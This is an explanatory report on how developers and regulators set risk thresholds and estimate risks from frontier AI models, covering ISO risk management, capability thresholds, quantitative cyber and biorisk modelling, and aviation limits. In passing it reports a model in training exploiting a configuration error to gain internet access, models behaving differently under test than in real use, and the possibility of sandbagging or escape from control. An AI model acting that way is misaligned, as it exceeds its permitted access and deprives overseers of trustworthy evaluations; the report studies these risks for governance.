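# Using risk estimates and thresholds to govern AI models from training to release

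## Risk estimates, thresholds and the stages of a model's life

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be before somebody has to act. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used such limits for decades, and since 2023 AI developers and governments have been working out how to apply them to AI models. In the simplest version, an organisation sets the limit in advance, estimates a model's risk, compares the two, and uses the result to help decide whether to train, use, release, restrict or withdraw the model.

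Most of the discussion concerns *frontier* models, which are general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop them. Criminals might use such a model to attack power grids, terrorists might use one to make a biological weapon, and a future model might escape human control. A company that releases a model accepts some level of these risks, whether or not it has written that level down.

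### Likelihood and severity

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. A risk estimate is a stated judgement of both, each of which can be given as a number (a 1% chance, 10,000 deaths), a range (1–5%) or a word ("likely", "severe"). Likelihoods come from historical data, models or expert judgement. Severity is usually measured in deaths, injuries or money, but it can also be expressed as a dangerous event, such as a terrorist group getting hold of a biological weapon. The likelihood of such an event is usually easier to estimate than the likelihood of the deaths that might follow, but it is harder to decide what likelihood of the event to accept.

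A widely used rival definition comes from ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), a general guideline that defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". This covers good outcomes as well as bad ones, and the objectives are the organisation's own, so a missed sales target counts. That is too broad for safety work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes its procedure from ISO 31000 but most of its content from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. This division seems right, since most of the people a frontier model could hurt do not work for the company that built it.

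### The risk management loop

ISO wrote its guideline for organisations of any size or sector. It is guidance only: as ISO points out, nobody can use it for certification. The procedure is easiest to follow with an example, so imagine a developer with a new model that is good at finding flaws in software. (The developer and all its numbers are invented.)

The developer begins by setting criteria for how much of each type of risk it will accept. It decides that the chance of criminals using the model in an attack that does at least $1 billion of damage must stay below 0.5% a year. Koessler and colleagues note that once companies have seen an estimate, they have strong incentives to argue that the estimated risk is acceptable. Fixing the limit beforehand makes that harder, though it also gives companies a new motive to understate the risk. ISO allows an organisation to revise its criteria along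 the way, so the protection depends on the company's restraint in doing so.

The next step is identification, in which the developer lists what could go wrong. For example, criminals might use the model to write malicious code or to search widely used programs for unknown flaws. ISO says the list should include sources of risk outside the organisation's control.

Analysis then assigns each item a likelihood and a consequence, taking into account existing safeguards and how certain the figures are. ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, and suggests combining several techniques where the consequences are severe. Our developer estimates 2% a year for the model with no safeguards.

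In the evaluation step, the developer finds that the estimated risk of 2% is well over the 0.5% threshold. ISO leaves the response to the organisation, which may decide to reduce the risk, study it further, keep its existing controls, rethink its objectives or do nothing more.

ISO's term for risk reduction is treatment. An organisation can drop the activity, remove the source of the risk, make the harm less likely or less severe, share the risk through insurance, or knowingly keep it. Ziosi and colleagues leave out the options that do not themselves reduce harm. Insurance, for example, may cover the developer's losses, but it does not help the victims of an attack. The imaginary developer trains its model to refuse requests for help with attacks and estimates the risk again at 1%, which is still too high. It then adds identity checks and account monitoring, and its third estimate is 0.4%.

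The steps form a loop that continues even after the risk estimate falls below the threshold. Safeguards may not work as intended and can introduce new risks, so ISO asks for monitoring and review throughout the process.

### Inherent and residual risk

The 2% in the example is the *inherent* risk, the risk before any safeguards, and the 0.4% is the *residual* risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are working. The limit applies to residual risk, so the developer may release a quite dangerous model if the safeguards are good enough.

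A residual risk figure combines two estimates, one of the model's danger and one of how much the safeguards reduce it, and either can be wrong. The developer believes that its safeguards remove four fifths of the risk. If they remove only half, the residual risk is 1%, twice the limit, even if the estimate of the model's danger was correct. The figure also holds only while the safeguards stay in place. Account monitoring can't stop a thief who has copied the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from running it on his own machines.

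### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

"Threshold" has three common meanings in AI policy, and people often confuse them. Koessler and colleagues distinguish them by what each one measures and what it is useful for.

A **compute threshold** is an amount of calculation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations. The law classes a general-purpose model above that threshold as posing "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. A 2023 US executive order set a threshold of 10^26 operations for reporting duties, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Both rules use computation because more of it has tended to produce more capable models. It is also easy to measure, and a developer can forecast it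 before training starts.

Compute is a poor measure of danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, points out that better algorithms can produce a high-risk model with less computation than people once thought necessary, while evaluators may waste time on harmless large models. Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and never to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

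A **capability threshold** is a level of ability that triggers additional safeguards or a halt when a model reaches it. The forum's example is the ability to give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers look for such abilities with structured tests called evaluations. Ability is much more closely tied to harm than computation is, but the amount of damage also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, whether they can get access to it, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues complained in 2024 that companies setting these thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and neglected how likely that was, which can make the thresholds stricter than the risk warrants.

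A **risk threshold** sets a limit in terms of harm itself. In Koessler and colleagues' template for cybercrime, a model may add no more than Y percentage points to the chance that criminals use it to do X dollars' worth of damage. Because risk thresholds can share a common unit, a company can hold its cyber risks and its biological risks to the same standard, whereas two capability thresholds may sit at very different levels of risk without anyone noticing. But a risk threshold is useless without a risk estimate, and estimates for frontier AI are still highly unreliable, because there have been few past incidents to learn from and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about the attackers.

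Koessler and colleagues describe two ways to use a risk threshold in spite of this. The direct way, which is usual in other industries, is to compare a risk estimate with the limit before each major decision. In the indirect way, the company does most of the analysis once, in advance. It chooses its risk limit, builds a risk model (a chain of steps from the source of danger to the harm), and uses the model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. Our imaginary developer might conclude that the risk would exceed its 0.5% limit once a model can break into a company network without expert help. Its staff would then test each new model for that ability, which is much easier than estimating the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack every time.

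They recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds set in this indirect way, with direct comparison as a supplement. In either case, the risk threshold should not determine the decision alone while estimates remain so weak. Crossing it might instead require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests. Such a decision is risk-informed, meaning that the estimate is considered alongside other factors.

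A limit is a risk threshold only if it includes a likelihood of harm, whatever a document calls it. Koessler and colleagues observe that OpenAI (2023), one of the earliest developer policies on the subject, used the term "risk thresholds" for what were really levels of capability.

### Where the decisions fall

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Dividing it further, into five stages, helps because what a developer can know changes at each stage.

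**Planning a training run.** There is no model to test yet, but the developer can extrapolate from the amount of computation it plans to use and the results of earlier models. It can then start the run, shrink it or postpone it. In 2026, Anthropic decided to delay the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks (pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict text). The company said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on TechCrunch.

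**Training.** Developers can track how a model changes during training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes tracking signs of misbehaviour through reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model improves by trial and reward, and using them in decisions about whether to continue. Abilities measured midway through training may understate those of the finished model. Training itself can also be dangerous. In September 2026 an OpenAI model in training exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. That month OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

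During **internal deployment**, the developer's own staff use the model, often giving it access to internal code and messages and to more of the internet than it had in training. The risk goes up, but the evidence also gets better because the model is now doing real tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from July in which limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model.

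**Release.** By this point the developer can test the finished model together with its safeguards, but cannot yet observe what a very large number of strangers will do with it or be sure that behaviour in tests will carry over. OpenAI's alignment researchers found that, contrary to what one would expect, models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, which is reassuring if the aim is to rank models. But applying a risk threshold requires estimating how often the bad behaviour happens, and that rate differed between tests and real use.

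**Operation after release.** Once a model is released, real use provides direct evidence of its risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, includes post-release monitoring and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments. A company that runs the model on its own servers can still tighten safeguards or withdraw it, but a company that has published the weights cannot recall the copies. Managing an open model's risks therefore depends almost entirely on what the developer knew at release.

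### How thresholds entered AI policy

The first developer policies appeared in 2023, with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and then, in December, the trial version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind followed in 2024. All three tied safeguards to what a model could do. Such policies are now generally called safety frameworks.

Governments took up the idea at a summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) announced voluntary promises by 16 companies, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Each company promised to assess risks throughout a model's life and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. It would continue developing or deploying a model only if it judged that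 residual risk would stay below those thresholds. If no safeguards could achieve that, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government had added further signatories by 7 February 2025.

Under the commitments, a company could define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model. This freedom is somewhat at odds with the promise about residual risk. Account monitoring lowers the risk from a model without changing its capabilities, so a company that has only a capability threshold hasn't stated what level the residual risk must stay below.

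Most companies nevertheless based their thresholds on capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum reported in February 2025 that capability thresholds had become the most common type in safety frameworks because risk was so hard to estimate. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability level until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", but it doesn't define that phrase numerically.

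The newest proposals also use capability thresholds. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared safety standards across the industry. According to InfoCom, companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set level of capability, measured by how well it predicts text and by other evaluations. One company's proposal can't show where the whole industry is heading, but this one gives no sign of a move towards limits on the probability of harm. Most developers with safety frameworks have written capability thresholds, and few have written a numerical limit on risk.

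## How the risk from an AI model is estimated

The imaginary developer needs a risk model to reach its estimate of 2% a year, which means putting a number on each step of the attack and combining the numbers. The estimate could not have come from a record of past events, because billion-dollar cyberattacks are rare and nobody has carried one out with an unreleased model.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe risk modelling as a combination of scenario building and risk estimation. Scenario building lays out the steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation assigns those steps a likelihood and a severity. The researchers found that most published attempts to estimate AI risk only measure what a model can do. But a capability score is only one input to a risk model, which also has to cover the attackers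 and their victims.

### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power draw their scenarios as trees. A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards to its causes. For example, criminals who want to lock a company's files and demand a ransom must get into its network, reach the machines that hold the important files, and run their own software there. All three steps have to happen, so engineers join them with an AND gate and multiply their probabilities to get the chance of the harm. When any one of several events is enough, such as different ways into the network, engineers use an OR gate. If criminals can trick an employee 30% of the time and exploit a flaw in the company's website 20% of the time, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%.

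An event tree works forwards from a first event, such as an employee opening an infected attachment, and branches wherever things could go differently. If antivirus software stops 80% of such infections, and staff notice half of the rest before they lose any files, then 80% of openings end harmlessly, 10% in a costly clean-up and 10% in a full attack. A fault tree leaves out partial outcomes like the clean-up because it has a single harm at the top.

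Both methods work best on systems whose parts the analyst can list, such as a reactor with its pumps and valves. An AI model's abilities emerge from training, and, as Touzet and colleagues point out, its developers have no complete blueprint of its internal logic. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) changes the engineers' procedure to account for this. The assessor looks for hazards under each of several aspects of the AI system instead of under each component. These aspects include its capabilities, its knowledge of a field and its means of acting on the world. The assessor then follows a workbook to trace causal chains forwards from the hazards and backwards from the harms, and records the reasoning behind each judgement.

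For likelihood they suggest a short formula, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

If an assessor puts these at 50%, 10% and 2%, the result is 0.1%. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands of likelihood instead of such exact figures, and set them against levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, in a ten-level matrix. An assessor who can't tell whether a likelihood is 0.2% or 0.8% may still be confident about the band. The drawback is that the imaginary developer's final estimate of 0.4% and its limit of 0.5% would probably fall into the same band.

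### From scenario to estimate in six steps

A hazard search that thorough can also produce more scenarios than anyone has time to study. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) raise this problem in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and propose a six-step method that models fewer scenarios in more detail. Most of the team work at SaferAI, a research organisation. They tried the method on cyberattacks and published the results separately in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025).

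The first step is to choose the scenarios. Each one combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Established lists of all three yield 560 combinations, most of which the team threw out. Some were unrealistic (hobbyists rarely break into well-guarded defence companies), some duplicated others, and some were attacks in which AI would make little difference. The team favoured types of attack that have been common. Nine scenarios remained, ranging from an amateur who redirects a small firm's invoices to a leading state that steals missile designs.

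Next, the modeller breaks each scenario into four main factors, which multiply together to give the expected damage per year: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage each success does. To break down the chance of success further, the team used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what hackers do into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving from one machine to another.

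It is hard to know when to stop splitting an attack into smaller steps. Smaller steps are easier for experts to estimate and to match with tests of a model's abilities. But each split assumes that attackers follow a particular route, and real attackers may take others. Two experts may also picture different attacks while estimating neighbouring steps, so that their combined estimates don't describe any attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues stop splitting once an expert can estimate the step, or earlier if there are good data on the step as a whole.

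The third step is to estimate the risk without AI. The team drew on police and government reports, security companies' statistics and case studies. Much of this material was two or three years old, which was useful because few attackers were using AI at the time. An expert then reviewed each scenario. To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, the team gave one reviewer a list of 12 probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, although the test involved only one reviewer and three errors.

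The fourth step is to pick indicators, which are measurements of a model's ability that can stand in for the help it would give an attacker. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Experiments with human participants would be more informative, but they are expensive and apply only to the model tested, which soon goes out of date. The team looked at two dozen cyber benchmarks and rejected nearly all of them, often because they used multiple-choice questions or had another AI mark the answers. They kept Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.

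In the fifth step, experts estimate what each factor would become if attackers had a model of a given ability. The sixth step combines their answers. Since every answer is a range, the team uses Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each factor from an expert's range, calculates the total damage, and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the experts are. In each round, the computer takes every value from the same expert, so it never combines an optimist's estimate of the number of attackers with a pessimist's estimate of the damage.

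### A worked example

Suppose the imaginary developer applies this, again with invented numbers, to criminals who lock companies' files for ransom. Without AI, criminals make 200 attacks a year. They get into the network in half of them, reach the important machines in a fifth of those, and lock the files in a tenth of those. The chance of success is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1%, so there are two successful attacks a year. At $5 million each, they cost $10 million.

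The developer's experts then estimate the same factors for a world in which criminals can use the new model without restriction.

| Factor | Without the model | With the model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 200 | 300 | × 1.5 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 0.5 | 0.6 | × 1.2 |
| Chance of then reaching the important machines | 0.2 | 0.4 | × 2 |
| Chance of then locking the files | 0.1 | 0.1 | none |
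| Damage per successful attack | $5 million | $5 million | none |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$10 million** | **$36 million** | **× 3.6** |

The model adds $26 million a year to the total. No factor more than doubled, but the total is 3.6 times what it was because the factors are multiplied together. A defence would help most by making companies' important machines as hard to reach as they were before. The total would then fall to $18 million a year, and the model would add only $8 million.

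However, the estimate can change a lot with its inputs. Suppose the experts put the number of attacks between 200 and 450, and the chance of reaching the important machines between 0.2 and 0.6. The model adds $2 million a year to the estimated risk if both values are at the bottom of their ranges, and $71 million if both are at the top. Either combination is unlikely, so analysts run simulations instead of multiplying the ends of the ranges. But this example treats only two of the five factors as uncertain, and the range would be wider if the other three were uncertain too.

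An average of this kind also doesn't show how likely criminals are to do at least $1 billion of damage in one attack, which is the probability that the developer's limit applies to. In the table, every successful attack does exactly $5 million of damage, so none comes close to $1 billion. Real damage is very uneven, with many small losses and a few enormous ones. Murray and colleagues admit that their method handles such extremes badly, which is a serious gap for a developer mainly worried about catastrophe. They asked their experts for the average damage and the uncertainty around it, and they think rare disasters should be modelled separately.

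### How experts produce the numbers

Someone has to judge that the developer's model raises the chance of reaching the important machines from 0.2 to 0.4, because the developer couldn't get these numbers from any record of attacks. That person's answer depends a good deal on how the question is asked.

Murray and colleagues tie each question to a benchmark task. They might ask an expert to suppose that a certain task is the hardest that a model can solve more than nine times out of ten, and then to estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to develop a particular kind of malware. The expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess, then says how confident she is that the true value lies within that range. Researchers designed this format to reduce overconfidence.

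Each expert first makes an estimate alone. The experts then meet to discuss their reasons while skilled forecasters question them, and each makes a second, private estimate. This method is called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", and is a variant of the Delphi method. It lets the experts learn from one another while making it harder for the most forceful speaker to determine everyone's estimate.

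The process is slow and can take up to a month of part-time work. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. For a single scenario, ransomware against small companies, each expert had to make 50 estimates (ten factors at five levels of AI ability), give a range and a reason for each, and then repeat them all after the discussion. So for the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play the part of five different experts, and one human expert checked the answers for anything implausible.

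The method used to pool experts' answers can matter more than any single answer. If five experts put the yearly chance of some disaster at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median, or middle answer, is 0.3%. The mean is 2.3%, nearly eight times as high, almost entirely because of one person. The median limits the effect of a wild guess, but it also discards the warning if the outlier is right. The SaferAI team's simulation draws on each expert equally often, so a single high estimate can pull up the average. In the ransomware results from human experts, the average was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes.

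Calibration tests can help organisers judge which experts to trust. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. The usual test is to ask experts for ranges on questions in their field whose answers the organiser already knows, and count how often the ranges contain the true answer. Some organisers then give more weight to the experts who did well. But an expert who can accurately estimate last year's ransomware payments may not be able to do the same for the effects of a model that doesn't exist yet.

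The SaferAI team gave its experts some calibration exercises, but could not score their estimates of AI's effects because it had no true answers to compare them with. As a weaker check, the team tested whether experts whose best guesses were far from everyone else's gave wider ranges, since they ought to be less sure. The correlation between an expert's distance from the others and the width of their range was 0.38 on average, but it varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts hardly allowed for disagreement. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline for the same factor, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Murray and colleagues note that even a group in perfect agreement might be far from the truth.

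### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was in phishing by amateurs, where AI can write personalised emails and collect information about the victims. A hypothetical system able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks raised the expected damage further. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attacks, while in others it mainly made them more likely to succeed or more damaging. AI helped ransomware gangs a lot against small companies but little against large ones. The range of plausible estimates for total damage also widened in almost every scenario as the AI became more capable.

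In the remaining two scenarios, espionage by a top state and ransomware against large companies, the estimated damage fell. The simulated experts' stated reason was that current AI tools would hinder highly skilled attackers. The team also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Because some of the baseline ranges had a long tail, this lowered the averages even where the language model estimated little change. Part of the fall is therefore an artefact of the method, and the same fault could be hiding part of the rise in other scenarios.

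Only the ransomware scenario for small companies has estimates from both human experts and the language model. Their probabilities for individual steps were within 6% of each other on average and never more than 15% apart. For quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, the language model's estimates were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the increase in total risk estimated by the human experts was in places more than ten times the simulated one. If the humans are closer to the truth, the other eight scenarios understate the risk. They probably also attribute too much of the increase to better attacks and too little to more numerous ones, because the language model's low estimates were for quantities.

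Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results are good enough to show the direction of change and to help rank priorities. The first use seems fair, but the second is harder to accept while a language model supplies most of the estimates and its errors are consistently in one direction.

### Estimates of epidemic risk

The best-known estimates of biological risk came from a simpler procedure. The Forecasting Research Institute published them in 2025 in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. According to its summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, they estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then how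 that chance would change under various assumptions about AI abilities and safeguards.

The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% assuming AI models had gained several new abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

The experts estimated the whole risk at once, so they could allow for routes to disaster that nobody had written down. But this means nobody can tell which step they disagree about. The median expert's estimate rises from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI models match top virologists by 2028, though that ability may not account for the whole rise. If models do reach that level, other things will probably have changed too, including AI's usefulness for detecting outbreaks and making vaccines, and perhaps the number of people who want to misuse AI.

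Luca Righetti (2025), in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a small model of a narrower risk, an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. He combined historical cases and expert judgement with the frequency of comparable events. He estimated that if AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them design worrying attack plans, the yearly chance of such an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. He put the increase at 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. Dividing the deaths by the added probability gives about 1.4 million deaths for an average epidemic, so the result depends as much on how deadly he expects an epidemic to be as on how much AI raises its probability.

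The two studies give similar estimates, a few tenths of a percent without the new abilities and 1% or somewhat more with them. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the studies estimate different events and both rely on expert opinion. Experience also couldn't soon show whether the estimates are right, because even if the true chance is 1.5% a year, 20 years would most likely pass without an epidemic.

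### A laboratory trial of one step

Researchers can test part of the chain with experiments. Righetti's calculation depends on how many more people could make a virus with AI's help. To study this, researchers can give one group of beginners an AI model, withhold it from another, and compare how well the two groups do.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a hands-on study of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and either had ten or fewer participants or were short. In this one, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks modelled on the procedure for building a virus from its known genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to work with or without language models. The investigators did not know who was in which group, independent judges assessed the results, and the team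 registered its analysis plan before learning the group assignments.

On the main measure, 5.2% of the group with language models succeeded (about four people), compared with 6.6% of the group without them (about five). When the researchers pooled the results of the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

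There were too few successes for the main result to show whether AI helped. A rough 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. This is some evidence against the 10-point rise in Righetti's calculation, at least for beginners using the models of mid-2025. But a 5-point rise, which would nearly double the success rate, remains quite possible.

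In the invented cyber example, suppose the developer ran a large, careful trial on the step of reaching the important machines and got the same interval, 0.74 to 2.62 times the baseline of 0.2. The chance of success at that step with the AI model would then lie between about 0.15 and 0.52. Even if the developer knew every other number exactly, the uncertainty in this one step would leave a twelvefold range in the risk the AI model adds, from $3 million to $37 million a year.

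For epidemic risk, the other steps are at least as uncertain, and the trial provides no evidence on how many people would attempt an attack, whether they could obtain the materials or how far a virus would spread. The models it tested are also more than a year old. An expert who had estimated the risk at 1.5% assuming much stronger AI would have little reason to change the estimate.

### Where risk models go wrong

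The most serious weakness is that a scenario nobody thought of adds nothing to the risk estimate. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours kinds of attack that have been common before. For example, experts had suggested to them that an AI agent might attack self-driving cars with self-spreading AI software, but all nine of their cyber scenarios start with a human attacker. None of the nine would cover the OpenAI model that gained limited internet access during training in September 2026.

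They reply that new kinds of attack would probably make up a small part of the total over the following 12 months. This is reasonable for the average cost of cybercrime, most of which comes from familiar crimes. It is much less convincing for catastrophes, which are the main concern of developers' thresholds. They also point out that if nobody has ever carried out a certain attack, its baseline is zero, so the modeller can't multiply it to get the risk with AI. And because each scenario has to be narrow for experts to estimate it, adding up the nine would not give the total risk from cyberattacks. A developer would need many more scenarios to decide whether to release a model.

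Another problem is that the steps depend on one another. Suppose half the companies in the worked example have weak defences and half have strong ones. With the model's help, criminals get into 90% of the weak companies and 30% of the strong ones. Once inside, they reach the important machines in 70% of the weak companies and 10% of the strong ones. The averages across the two groups are 0.6 and 0.4, as in the table, and multiplying them gives 0.24. But the correct figure is 0.33, because the same companies tend to fail at both steps. This raises the expected damage from $36 million a year to almost $50 million.

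Murray and colleagues deal with this by asking experts for the chance that each step succeeds given that the previous one did. The companies that criminals have already broken into are mostly weak ones, so an expert who follows the instruction will answer 0.55 instead of 0.4, which makes the product right. If the expert thinks of companies in general, the answer will be wrong, and the mistake won't be visible in the result. The method also leaves out some links. For instance, the model treats the number of attackers and the chance of success as unrelated, although more criminals would probably try an attack that has become more likely to succeed.

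The most dangerous link of this sort is the estimates' shared reliance on test scores. If testers fail to bring out everything a model can do, or the model deliberately underperforms (researchers call this sandbagging), every estimate that depends on its scores will be too low. Murray and colleagues have not yet included this possibility, but they expect it would outweigh every other uncertainty if they did.

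Even an accurate score may correspond poorly to real attacks. The team found no suitable benchmark for deceiving people, so they used hacking puzzles and software flaws to estimate that ability as well. Yet the scenario with the largest increase was phishing, which consists mainly of deceiving people.

The method also assumes that a model that can solve a hard task can solve all the easier ones. This was far from true of the best system on BountyBench that the team knew of, which had solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. To convert this result into a single level, the team added up the positions, which gives 113, and found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose positions add up to no more than that. This run is tasks 1 to 14. The risk model therefore treats the system as able to solve those 14 tasks and nothing harder, although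 it had solved only two of them and three much harder ones.

Murray and colleagues call this procedure imperfect but argue that the alternatives are worse. Nobody can run a realistic trial in which a leading state's hackers attack a defence company with and without AI. Trials can also measure only existing models, while benchmark tasks let experts consider future ones. The procedure relies on expert opinion, but they note that the nuclear industry does too where data are missing.

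Some of the simplifications make the risk look larger. The cyber models assume that attackers have full use of the AI system and that defenders do nothing new in response, so they estimate something close to the inherent risk (2% in the earlier example), not the residual risk (0.4%). The team left out safeguards because determined attackers could still get around them. For when safeguards improve, it suggests multiplying the estimate by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. Missing scenarios and cautious simulated experts make the risk look smaller, but there is no reason to think that the errors cancel out.

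The strongest argument for publishing such uncertain numbers is that other people can check them. If one expert thinks that AI will double the number of attacks and another thinks it will make no difference, they can see what they disagree about, whereas two experts who both call the risk "significant" may not notice that they disagree. Numerical predictions can also be tested against what happens. Murray and colleagues propose to register predictions before other researchers run trials, and to compare their models with what security companies observe. That comparison will be hard to interpret because AI models and criminals' habits are both changing quickly. But one of their ransomware models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each gang will carry out substantially more attacks in which it both steals and locks a company's data, and Murray and colleagues expect the increase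 to be large enough for security companies to see.

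## How an acceptable level of risk is set

The imaginary developer will accept a 0.5% yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack. Someone had to choose that limit rather than calculate it. A risk model can show that the risk is 2% or 0.4%, but no formula shows whether either is acceptable, according to the US Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), a survey of limits around the world by Sandia National Laboratories.

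People who write about AI often quote limits set by regulators in other industries. Several of these numbers have a narrower meaning than they seem to.

### One in a billion flight hours

A well-known limit comes from aviation, where a catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours (10^-9 per hour). *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on the systems of large aircraft, applies this limit separately to each "failure condition", which is one way the aircraft's systems can go wrong, such as losing all the flight controls at once. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Milder failures have looser limits, about 10^-7 per flight hour for those that could kill or seriously injure a few people and 10^-5 for those that might cause lesser injuries.

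British regulators worked out the number in the 1960s for Concorde. They took the chance of a severe accident to be about one in a million flight hours, and roughly estimated that faults in an aircraft's systems caused a tenth of such accidents. Concorde's systems should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up the probability of every possible failure to check this would have been impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

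10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

The limit is therefore not an accident rate, and the FAA warns against reading it as one. In a fleet of 10,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year (30 million hours in total), a single failure condition exactly at the limit would cause a catastrophe about once in 33 years. If all 100 failure conditions were at the limit, there would be about three catastrophes a year.

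*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the limit as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents and converts it to one in 114,155 plane-years. But the limit applies to each failure condition separately, so with 100 failure conditions the figure would be about one in 1,140 years of continuous flight. That figure covers only failures of the aircraft's systems. It excludes pilots' mistakes, and the FAA doesn't think anyone can usefully put a probability on those.

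Meeting the number is also not enough for approval. With very narrow exceptions, the FAA does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer calculates it to be. It won't accept a calculation of 10^-9 if experience indicates that the failure can happen. For some emergency exit equipment and lighting, it requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead of probability calculations, because too many different circumstances can lead to an evacuation. An AI developer that adopted the 10^-9 threshold without these other rules would probably be leaving out the part of the method that does the most for safety.

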